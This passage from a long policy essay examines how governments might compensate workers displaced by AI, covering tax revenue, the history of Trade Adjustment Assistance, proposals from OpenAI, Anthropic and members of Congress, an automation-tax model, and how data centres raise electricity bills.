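Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks the 9 per cent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a retiring accountant need not retrain as a nurse if a young person enters nursing instead of accounting. This would help over ten years, since retirement shrinks an occupation by about a quarter in a decade if careers last 40 years and nobody new joins. But in the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth in three and a half years, and retirement would reduce it by only about 9 per cent in that time. Tabarrok accepts that these adjustments do little by 2030. They also don't restore the pay of people who remain in the occupation, and young people who can't enter it lose too.

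He also suggests compensating workers by taxing their wages less and everyone's spending more. If workers do 45 per cent of the spending, each dollar moved from wage taxes to consumption taxes saves them 55 cents, which owners of capital pay instead. Moving taxes worth 5 per cent of output would give workers 2.75 per cent of output. But that gain would be shared among everyone who earns wages, including the electricians whose pay had jumped. On the figures in the table, cognitive workers would gain only about 1.2 per cent of output, after losing 9 per cent. Unemployed people would pay higher prices and get no tax cut, so they would still need payments, as Tabarrok says.

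As evidence that governments can raise this much money, he points out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of output in 2020, and that when Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, compensation cost roughly 5 per cent of its output. The unemployment benefits are the better precedent, since Congress expanded them within weeks, but the expansion was temporary. Britain paid compensation only once, and political influence helped decide who received it. The money went to slaveowners, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

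### What counts as being no worse off?

All of these calculations require only that workers earn what they would have earned without AI. In the 5 per cent case, workers receive none of the gain from AI, while the income of capital owners rises by 84 per cent. Many people would regard that division as unfair, although neither group as a whole has become poorer. Different standards of fairness lead to very different transfers.

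| Standard for workers as a whole | Transfer at 5% growth and a 45% labour share | Transfer at 10% growth and a 22.9% labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as when AI arrived | None | 0.2% of output |
| Earn as much as without AI | None | 5.3% |
| Also receive half the gain from AI | 13% | 32% |
| Keep 60% of output | 15% | 37% |

In the fast-growing economy, the size of the transfer needed depends on the target set for workers. Output multiplies by 2.6 in ten years, yet without a transfer workers earn slightly less than at the start. A transfer of 5.3 per cent gives them the ordinary growth they would have had anyway. The transfer would have to be about seven times as large for them to keep their old share.

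The gap between the standards widens with time. In the standard models that Forethought discusses, labour's share of income falls to zero in the limit. If that happened and the economy kept growing by 10 per cent a year, matching what workers would have earned without AI would take 28 per cent of output after ten years but only 6 per cent after thirty. People who had once lived on their wages would then be no poorer than in a world without AI, but they would receive only that small share of a much richer society's income.

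The lower standard is defensible because compensation is meant to make up for a loss, and missing out on part of a new gain is a different complaint. But nobody can observe how much workers would have earned without AI, so the two sides could argue indefinitely over what workers were owed. Statisticians can at least measure labour's share of income, even if they disagree about the best method.

### How much growth do other forecasts assume?

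Tabarrok's 5 and 10 per cent growth rates are far above recent experience. American growth during the internet boom peaked at 4.7 per cent in 1999. Other economists have published scenarios with much smaller gains.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how four scenarios would affect the US federal budget over 30 years. In the first, everyone's income grows by the same proportion. In the second, growth is equally fast, but the richest fifth of people receive the whole gain. The third adds job losses affecting about 3 million people at a time. In the fourth, growth is faster, but many people permanently lose work and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth.

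| Scenario | Output compared with the path without AI | Who receives the gain | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 1.6% higher | Mostly owners; workers gain slightly | 3.9% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 8.3% higher | Mostly owners; cognitive workers lose | 4.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 32% higher | Owners and workers outside cognitive jobs | 11.9% |
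| Dynan and colleagues, shared gains, after 30 years | 16% higher | Everyone in proportion | No change |
| Dynan and colleagues, job losses, after 30 years | 16% higher | Richest fifth | 1 point higher |
| Dynan and colleagues, capital gains most, after 30 years | 35% higher | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 2 points higher |

These scenarios are not forecasts, and neither paper gives probabilities for them. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output about 9 per cent higher by 2030. The unemployment figures in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios understate the loss of work because they exclude people who stop looking for jobs, who make up as much as 4 per cent of adults.

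In Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, the largest gain takes 30 years to reach the size that Tabarrok's 5 per cent case reaches in ten. At that pace, displaced workers would need help long before most of the gain arrived. But a slower change would displace fewer people at once, so helping them would cost less each year.

### What happens to tax revenue?

Governments would need more money for displaced workers just as AI reduced the wages they tax. Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a November brief from the research organisation RAND. Other sources, including Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, put the figure at 84 per cent. The higher figure counts all personal income tax as a tax on work, although people also pay it on dividends, capital gains and business profits.

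RAND's brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with the largest effect on well-paid people such as lawyers and software developers. Well-paid workers pay a large share of income tax, so losing their salaries would hurt the budget more than losing the same number of average salaries. RAND's four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices.

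*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) finds a problem for tax revenue whether AI is expensive or cheap. If a few suppliers charge high prices, most of the wages that AI replaces become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labour. If competition makes AI cheap, customers gain, but there is less profit to tax, and falling prices shrink tax receipts further. Lower prices would also reduce some of the government's costs, but not its existing debts. Price and Suresh conclude that even if displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, the damage to the budget would be as large as in a recession.

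#### Faster growth, lightly taxed

Dynan and colleagues assume that the federal government would tax the extra capital income from AI at an average rate of about 15 per cent, after allowing for avoidance and evasion, compared with 25.9 per cent on the income of the richest fifth in general. The lower rate makes a large difference to federal debt. Output grows much more in their last scenario than in their second, yet after 30 years debt is lower by 49 per cent of output in both. If workers in the richest fifth had shared the extra income, the reduction would have been 94 per cent of output.

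In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, owners gain 33 and cognitive workers lose 12. At a 15 per cent rate, existing taxes would collect about 5 of the owners' gain, which would cover less than half of the workers' loss unless the government raised taxes.

Even the improvement in federal debt is smaller than it looks. When everyone shares the gains, debt after 30 years is lower by 39 per cent of output, but 30 points of that come from public spending falling behind the rest of the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages, so retired people become poorer relative to workers. If Congress kept pensions and public services in line with incomes, as it has generally done with many other programmes, much of the saving would disappear and couldn't be used for compensation.

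Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which makes the government's debt more expensive. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, gave the same warning in a report covered by Fortune (2026). Reason (2026) published an estimate that a productivity boom like that of the late 1990s would eventually bring in extra revenue worth 1.8 per cent of output a year, but would still leave a massive deficit. The United States would therefore have many uses for any extra revenue besides compensation.

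#### Could the tax base disappear?

The think tank ITIF takes the opposite view. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, it calculates that tax revenue would fall below its starting level only if labour's share dropped from 57 per cent to about 21 per cent within ten years. ITIF considers such a drop close to impossible, since the share fell only slightly between the 1950s and 2023.

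This threshold is so low mainly because ITIF compares future revenue with revenue in the first year. A government whose revenue hasn't grown for ten years would struggle to pay for an ageing population. ITIF's results also imply growth of about 4.5 per cent a year, which is roughly the past average before subtracting inflation. With 2 per cent real growth, its method gives a threshold of about 39 per cent. But ITIF also assumes that the government collects no extra tax on income that moves from labour to capital, which works against its own conclusion.

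Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most a government could raise by taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output. This is compatible with ITIF's result. In Tabarrok's 5 per cent case, a constant tax on wages would raise as much money as without AI, but a quarter less as a share of output. Whether that revenue is enough depends on what the government has to buy. If the pay of builders and care workers rose by a third, as it does in the extreme scenario, the same revenue would pay for fewer of them.

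Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. They also consider a much later economy in which AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, so consumption taxes would fail too. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4 per cent a year in their simplest model. This scenario is far more speculative than the near-term problem of falling revenue from income and payroll taxes.

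### Being able to pay and choosing to pay

Most of these calculations suggest that a country transformed by AI could afford to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz warned in 2017 that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show only that compensation is possible and don't say how it can happen. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI developer, raises the same problem alongside some very large estimates of growth. Its paper concludes that getting the money to people who bear the costs is "not something growth delivers by itself".

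American history gives mixed evidence on whether a richer electorate chooses more redistribution. Dynan and colleagues note that the median American's real income is more than 50 per cent higher than half a century ago, yet public support for raising taxes is still quite limited. Congress has expanded public health insurance and tax credits for low earners, but it also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and cut benefits in 2025.

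Baker (2026) is more hopeful in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*. American productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, and most people's wages grew quickly. He gives much of the credit to unions, which about a third of private-sector workers belonged to in the 1950s. This period is good evidence that fast growth can be widely shared. But workers in those years received their share mainly through wages, and they would lose the power to bargain for wages if employers no longer needed them. The period is therefore weaker evidence that voters would approve large transfers to people without work.

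Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, replies that rich countries already support many people who do not work, including children and retired people, and that more productive technology makes this easier. The means of sharing the gains exist, but his editor, John Thomason, added that whether the country will use them "is another matter entirely".

Politicians and newspapers may not even discuss the problem. In 2026, the political scientist Ben Ansell wrote a paper for a British think tank about how to pay for public services, including what to do if AI eroded the tax base. He recalls in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell, 2026) that newspapers and a leading opposition politician attacked a minor proposal to tax wealthy pensioners who still worked, while the much larger AI question made no headlines. In his case, an immediate dispute over who would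 pay a small tax drew attention away from a larger and more distant cost, and promises of growth played no part.

### Losses that money may not repair

Losing a job can damage people's health for decades. Dynan and colleagues summarise research finding that American men who lost jobs after many years with an employer were much more likely to die in the following year than similar men who kept theirs. The difference faded but was still visible 20 years later. Death rates also rose over the 15 years after the North American Free Trade Agreement in areas it exposed to more competition, especially among men of working age. Some of these deaths may have resulted from lost income or health insurance, which compensation could replace, but payments that arrived years later would have come too late.

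Work can also provide purpose and company. In an experiment in a refugee camp, giving people jobs improved their wellbeing more than giving them money alone, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to continue for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to spend the day, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. But when 12,000 Americans were asked in a survey to imagine robots doing almost every job better and more cheaply, 67 per cent said this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21 per cent said it would be mostly good.

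Part of this loss depends on what society expects of people. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no job. Retirement had made being without a job normal instead of embarrassing. If it became normal at 40, it might hurt less, but social expectations may change much more slowly than AI does.

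A country could also spread the remaining work more evenly. Fortune (2026) reported Tabarrok's argument that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day working week reduce working hours by the same amount. He wants governments to declare an "AI dividend" and create more holidays. Shorter weeks would let more people keep their jobs and colleagues, but the work must be easy to divide, and an unemployed accountant, for example, cannot take over two days of a nurse's week.

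## Were workers compensated after trade opened, and what is proposed for AI?

Freer trade is the best-documented case of a government promising gains for the whole country and help for the losers. When President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs, he argued that workers who lost their jobs to imports "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". Congress agreed in 1962 and created a programme to help them, as Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts. The hardest test of that promise came about 40 years later, when imports from China surged.

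### The China trade shock

Chinese exports to the United States grew quickly in the 1990s and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets. Some specialised in goods such as furniture and toys that China now sold cheaply, while others faced little Chinese competition. American demand for furniture might have changed for reasons unrelated to China, so Autor and his colleagues predicted each area's exposure from what China sold to other rich countries.

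For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Annual earnings fell by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. Most of that $58 was medical care, pensions and disability benefits, and 23 cents came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had created for these workers.

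In 2025 Autor, Dorn and colleagues reported that the affected areas had more than regained the lost jobs by 2019. But most of the new workers had been too young to work when the imports arrived, and many held low-paid service jobs. Few of the original factory workers had recovered. Similarly, many telephone operators displaced in the 1920s did not find other work, although younger women did.

Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated in 2019 that trade with China lowered American prices enough to be worth about $400,000 to consumers for each job lost, and that prices fell most for goods that poorer households buy. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter have estimated that long-serving men who lose a job in a mass layoff lose 1.4 to 2.8 years' pay over the rest of their careers, or $70,000 to $140,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year. On these figures, consumers could have compensated displaced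 workers in full and kept most of the gain, so trade with China would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. The comparison leaves out people who kept their jobs at lower pay, and other economists find smaller gains. In *Slicing the Pie* (2023), Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi found that the average American gained, but that some groups lost up to five times as much as the average person gained.

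### Who received Trade Adjustment Assistance

The 1962 law offered workers up to 75 per cent of their previous wage for a year, and longer if they were retraining. To qualify, they had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Officials rejected all 26 applications filed in the first six years and approved none until November 1969.

Congress loosened the programme's rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then applied the rules more strictly and tried to abolish the programme. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to less than 15 per cent in both 1981 and 1982. By then, unions had begun calling the programme "burial insurance" because it paid a little to workers whose jobs nobody had tried to save.

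From 2004 to 2006, at the height of the China shock, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth compares this with Autor, Dorn and Hanson's estimate that the shock eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. The figures cover different periods, so they do not give an exact rate of coverage, but ten years at that pace would have reached only 1.3 million people, including many who had lost their jobs to imports from other countries. The programme also spent only about $1.3 billion in the five years to 2000, or roughly $1 a year for each American.

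A 2009 expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance admitted service workers for the first time, and about 280,000 people qualified in 2010. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in 2022. Dynan and colleagues note that nobody who lost a job after 30 June of that year can receive benefits, and the programme now serves only workers who were already approved. Donald Trump's second administration has proposed closing it.

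Politicians discussed the losers from trade for decades and passed several laws to help them, but usually as part of a bargain over something else. Kennedy needed union support for lower tariffs, and in 2002 Democrats demanded a larger programme in return for their votes on trade negotiations. When the parties later disagreed over trade, these bargains no longer protected the programme. Equitable Growth adds that supporters of freer trade used the programme's existence as an excuse to avoid policies that might have prevented more of the job losses. This is close to the deferral version of the crowding-out claim, because a promise of help replaced other action and most of the help never came.

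### Did the help work?

For a long time, even researchers who studied the programme's participants thought poorly of it. In a 2012 evaluation for the US Department of Labor, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers who did not take part. After four years, the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings. But they had given up so much pay while training that their total income was lower, even counting their benefits. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

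That estimate may be too pessimistic. The participants were looking for work during the Great Recession, four years may be too short to see the full benefit of training, and workers who joined the programme may have had worse prospects from the start. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved far more petitions than others from the same industry. Benjamin Hyman addressed the last problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. He found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 while they trained. The advantage faded in states that offered only short courses.

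The programme also provided wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. If a new job paid less than the old one, the government covered half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just over 50 with those just under 50, who did not qualify. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they earned $18,000 more over four years. The insurance brought in more revenue than it cost, because people who returned to work sooner paid taxes.

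Wage insurance helps people return to work, but it makes up for only part of a long-term loss of pay. Suppose a worker who earned $50,000 takes a job that pays $40,000, and the insurance pays her $5,000 a year for two years. If her pay stays $10,000 lower for ten years, she recovers $10,000 of a $100,000 loss.

Dynan and colleagues raise two further objections. Wage insurance could discourage people from holding out for a better job, although the evidence suggests this problem is small. It can also seem unfair, because two people who do the same job for the same pay receive different amounts if one used to earn more. Any payment based on past losses will have this effect.

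Helping workers who lost out from trade also seems to have reduced opposition to it. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where officials had turned down a greater share of the workers who asked for help. Workers' disappointment at being refused may explain part of that difference.

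### How far trade resembles AI

Like cheap imports, AI can lower prices for almost everyone while reducing the value of some workers' skills. But AI differs from trade in several ways that would make it harder to compensate those workers.

Customs officials record imports, so an investigator can check whether a furniture factory's customers switched to Chinese suppliers. Nobody keeps a similar record of jobs that disappear because a company uses a chatbot. Even with trade data, workers often waited months or years for a decision. A bipartisan group of senators has proposed better federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, but companies would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

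Trade Adjustment Assistance was for people who had lost a job, so a similar programme for AI would miss young people whom firms never hired. Chinese imports hit particular factory towns, whereas AI may affect some workers in almost every city.

Workers had some political leverage over trade because presidents needed votes in Congress to pass trade bills. Companies don't need Congress's approval to adopt AI. But the winners from AI may be easier to tax, because a few firms supply most of the advanced models and chips, while the gains from Chinese imports were spread among millions of shoppers.

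Equitable Growth favours better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those whom AI has hurt in unusual ways. If only workers displaced by AI got better support, the government could end up giving a well-paid lawyer who lost her job to AI much more than a cleaner who lost his because his employer went bankrupt. Helping everyone costs more, but it avoids having to determine why each worker lost their job, which delayed many trade cases.

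### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2026 OpenAI published a twelve-page paper proposing a public wealth fund, which would own assets on behalf of all citizens and pay them the returns. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that the paper also supports higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, taxes on companies' lasting profits from AI, and "taxes related to automated labor". The paper warns that the gains could go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Under its proposals, unemployment benefits, cash help and training vouchers would expand automatically if job losses reached set levels, and shrink again when conditions improved.

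OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund, according to The Decoder, though Fortune described a fund that companies would seed with donated shares. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises the fund's "vague mechanisms". In the paper, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them.

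Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund paid for by a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which would give Americans shares in the companies, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Half of Anthropic at its November offering price and half of OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking would be worth about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $4,000 per American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get about $160 annually from those two stakes.

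A public wealth fund would share the gains from AI, but its payments would not replace anyone's salary. They would grow if AI companies became much more valuable, which is also when more workers might need them. The fund would not measure individual losses, so a displaced translator would receive the same amount as a surgeon whose income had doubled.

Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in public ownership over a tax on profits. A new Congress can cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, but selling the public's shares would probably meet more resistance. Companies also look for ways to avoid taxes, but they try to increase returns to shareholders, who would include the public. However, the government would have to decide which firms count as AI companies, prevent politicians from using the shares to favour their friends, and protect public finances if share prices fall. If it borrowed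 to buy the shares, taxpayers would be making a leveraged bet on the stock market.

Anthropic published an economic framework alongside Amodei's June essay. It sets out different responses for three levels of unemployment:

- At about 5 per cent, the government would expand investment accounts for citizens and let them hold stakes in AI companies. It would also offer training grants and wage insurance and reward firms that kept their workers.
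- At about 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance, help people pay for basic needs and encourage firms to replace workers more gradually.
- At unprecedented levels, it would need new taxes to fund long-term support, such as a basic income or a public wealth fund.

A basic income would be by far the most expensive of these measures. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

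The unemployment rate is a simple trigger that anyone can check, but it can miss much of the harm. It was still low in late 2026, even though firms were hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and recommends watching wages, underemployment, labour's share of income and how many people are looking for work. It does not say what levels should trigger payments.

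### A tax that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, childcare and care for older people, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Companies would pay the higher of 2 per cent of the value of the tokens their models processed and 3 per cent of their AI revenue. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data.

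Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or lower, and would rise if unemployment went higher. According to PolicyRisk, the bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. U-4 therefore includes some discouraged graduates whom the official rate leaves out.

At the starting rates, the tax would save few jobs directly. Suppose a company pays a clerk $60,000 a year, plus about $4,600 in payroll tax, and can replace him with an AI service that costs $10,000. If the supplier passed on the full 3 per cent tax, the service would cost another $300, and the company would still save more than $54,000 a year.

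The tax would also raise a modest sum at first. Three per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue in late 2026 would come to about $3.5 billion a year, enough to fund 70,000 public jobs at $50,000 each. Taxing other AI suppliers would raise more, though some of the revenue comes from abroad and might escape the tax. The case for the bill depends more on the higher rates that would apply if unemployment rose.

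PolicySoup's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees. Unless Congress passes it, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would benefit | What would start it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, April 2026 | Not decided | Every citizen | No trigger for the fund | Company proposal |
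| Sanders's public wealth fund | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | The American public | Passage of the law | Bill |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The government, with new taxes if unemployment became extreme | Mainly displaced and unemployed workers | Unemployment of about 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level | Company proposal |
| Casar's token tax, August 2026 | Large AI companies | People hired for publicly funded jobs, and those they serve | Tax begins a year after the law passes and rises with unemployment | Bill in committee |

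### The AI layoff trap

Most arguments for taxing AI are about replacing lost revenue or helping workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that a tax on automation could also make companies better off, because workers are customers, and when one firm cuts jobs, other firms lose sales.

Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and their workers are among their customers. A worker costs 100, and AI can do her job for 60, so replacing her saves 40. Even after she finds other work or receives benefits, she spends 60 less on the ten firms' products. Each firm loses 6 in sales, so the firm that replaced her is 34 better off and the other nine are 6 worse off. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves 40 but loses 60 in sales, so each ends up 20 worse off.

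The owners may foresee this and still be unable to stop it. A firm that kept its workers would lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, without saving anything on wages. Firms would also tend to break an agreement to limit automation, since each would gain by doing so and outsiders could not easily see how much work it had automated.

In the model, the sales lost for each replaced worker are

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w,

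where w is the wage, η is the share of it that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the share of workers' income that they spend on these firms' products. In the example, w is 100, η is 0.25 and λ is 0.8, so ℓ is 60. With N equal firms, each bears only ℓ ÷ N of the loss it causes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on each automated task of

tax = ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N).

With ten firms, this is 54. A firm that replaced a worker would save 40, lose 6 in sales and pay 54, leaving it 20 worse off. It would therefore keep the worker, which is also the best choice for the ten firms together.

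A tax on profits would not have this effect in the model, because the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it. A basic income would not change the choice either, since people would receive it whether or not a firm automated. Retraining and wage insurance would help, because workers who recover more of their income spend more. More competition makes the problem worse, whereas a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and take it into account.

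Automation is not always harmful in this model. If AI saved 70 per worker and the lost sales were only 35, replacing some workers would benefit all the firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that, with numbers like these, firms in a very competitive market would automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

The model shows how the trap could arise, but not how large it is in practice. Its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and the problem shrinks once they spend some. It also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. Part of firms' losses comes from lower prices, which help buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates consumers' gains when AI raises output. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the result would reverse, and the government should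 subsidise automation. The researchers consider this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

Even with a perfectly designed automation tax, whether displaced workers gain depends on how the government uses the revenue. If it returned the money to the firms, their profits would recover, but the workers they had already replaced would receive nothing.

### Objections to taxing AI

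A token tax is much cruder than the tax in the layoff model, because it applies to useful AI as well as AI that replaces people. A hospital that used AI to help its doctors read scans would pay the tax even if it dismissed nobody. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, an extract from an interview with Casar, raises the common objection that taxing what businesses use to make other products is less efficient than taxing their profits. A tax on AI can steer a firm away from the cheapest production method more than a profits tax would. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, similarly recommend treating AI that people use as a final service differently from AI that businesses use as productive capital.

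Casar replies that a tax on AI would raise money even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies became profitable. This argument is strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had large revenues but operating losses in 2026. It is weaker for Nvidia, because a corporate tax can already capture its enormous profits.

He also argues that the present system is biased against workers, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from July 2026, makes the same point but warns that the "pay" of an AI system is hard to measure. If a government taxed only AI bought from outside suppliers, large firms might build their own, so the paper suggests adding a tax on data centres. Casar's bill would tax companies that ran open-weight models themselves if they used them to reduce workforce costs, but officials would again have to work out why a job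 had disappeared.

Another way to correct the bias is to tax work less. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by about 15 per cent. But those taxes fund public pensions and health insurance for older people, and many Americans support these benefits because they feel they have earned them by paying in.

Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* describes a proposal to make some tax reforms now but delay others until AI is much more autonomous, because introducing the delayed reforms early could reduce efficiency. A high tax in one country could also push AI companies to invest elsewhere.

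Some critics oppose the spending more than the tax. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that similar safety nets failed in the past and could leave millions of people idle. The early evaluations of trade assistance lend this some support, but people who qualified for wage insurance returned to work sooner, which counts against it.

### Promises before and after the losses

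A government can decide who will pay before many workers lose their jobs, or wait until it knows more about the losses. Waiting reduces the risk of taxing a useful technology to solve a problem that never comes. But by then the winners may be rich enough to resist paying, and displaced workers may already have spent their savings. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the size of the job losses doesn't excuse failing to help workers now.

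A rule can settle in advance whether to act and let the amount depend on later conditions. Casar's tax would rise with unemployment, and OpenAI's proposed benefits would expand when job losses reached set levels. Altman's 2021 plan tied full payments to economic growth, which could have delayed them during a slump, when displaced workers most needed money. Anthropic's thresholds are recommendations, so Congress would still have to act when unemployment reached them.

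Insurance also sets the terms of compensation in advance. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan, added details and costs in October 2026 to his proposal for protecting workers from disruption by AI. In 2005, he and two colleagues had proposed national wage insurance for displaced workers. Public insurance of this kind would substitute for the private insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz described as missing.

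Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed a broader bill that month, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, whatever the cause of the job loss, and would create a jobseeker allowance and a "transition wage" for people who retrain. An earlier draft by Wyden and Senator Michael Bennet included an allowance of the same name for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, including new graduates, so it could reach some of those whom firms never hired.

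None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and the money companies had promised was voluntary. Anthropic committed $350 million alongside its framework, with $200 million for economic policy research and $150 million for early-career fellowships. Divided among the 208,000 people whose layoffs companies had attributed to AI, that sum would have given each about $1,700. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Trump said in June he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public and that he thought they would agree. Voluntary payments can begin without Congress, but companies can stop them when profits fall or priorities change, and displaced workers cannot demand them. Anthropic says that voluntary action "isn't a substitute for a government response".

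Compulsory funding can fail too. The Trade Act of 1974 created a trust fund for displaced workers that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation. If it had, the money would have increased automatically during the China shock.

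## Who pays for data centres' electricity and for the works used to train AI?

By December 2026 the United States had no programme specifically for workers who lose their jobs to AI. But authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites had won a $1.5 billion settlement, and electricity customers had pushed companies, regulators and dozens of towns to act on the cost of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Both groups made their demands while companies and governments were promising that AI would enrich the whole country.

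### How a data centre changes other people's bills

An electricity bill covers the power itself, the cost of keeping enough power stations ready for the busiest hours, and the wires. A new data centre can affect all three.

In a competitive wholesale market, every power station that runs receives the price charged by the most expensive one. Suppose a region uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour, all from stations that charge $30 per MWh. A data centre adds 5 MWh, which only a $40 station can supply, so the price rises to $40 for everyone. The data centre pays $200 an hour for its power, and existing customers pay an extra $1,000 an hour. That extra money goes to the owners of the $30 stations, not to the AI company. The price should fall if it attracts new power stations, but that can take years.

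Some grid operators also hold auctions in which they pay power stations to be available in a future year. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, raised its demand forecasts as developers announced data centres. Its auction price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024 to $329 for 2026, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review that Google's charitable arm supported. Existing customers pay the higher price as well as new ones.

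A large customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of the wires. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so each kWh carries 10 cents of network costs. A data centre then buys another 200 million kWh a year. If connecting it adds $10 million a year, the network cost falls to about 9.2 cents per kWh. If it adds $40 million, the cost rises to about 11.7 cents. The break-even point is $20 million, because network costs then rise by a fifth, in proportion to sales.

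Cost-sharing rules then determine who pays. Utilities often classify a new transmission line as benefiting the whole system and charge everyone for it, even if a data centre made it necessary. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis which found that customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for projects to connect data centres. In Texas, a large customer's share of transmission costs depends on its use at four summer peaks in demand. A data centre that switches off then reduces the load on the grid when it is busiest, but avoids most of the charge for lines it uses all year. Texas legislators ordered a review of the method in 2025.

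### Have data centres raised bills so far?

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
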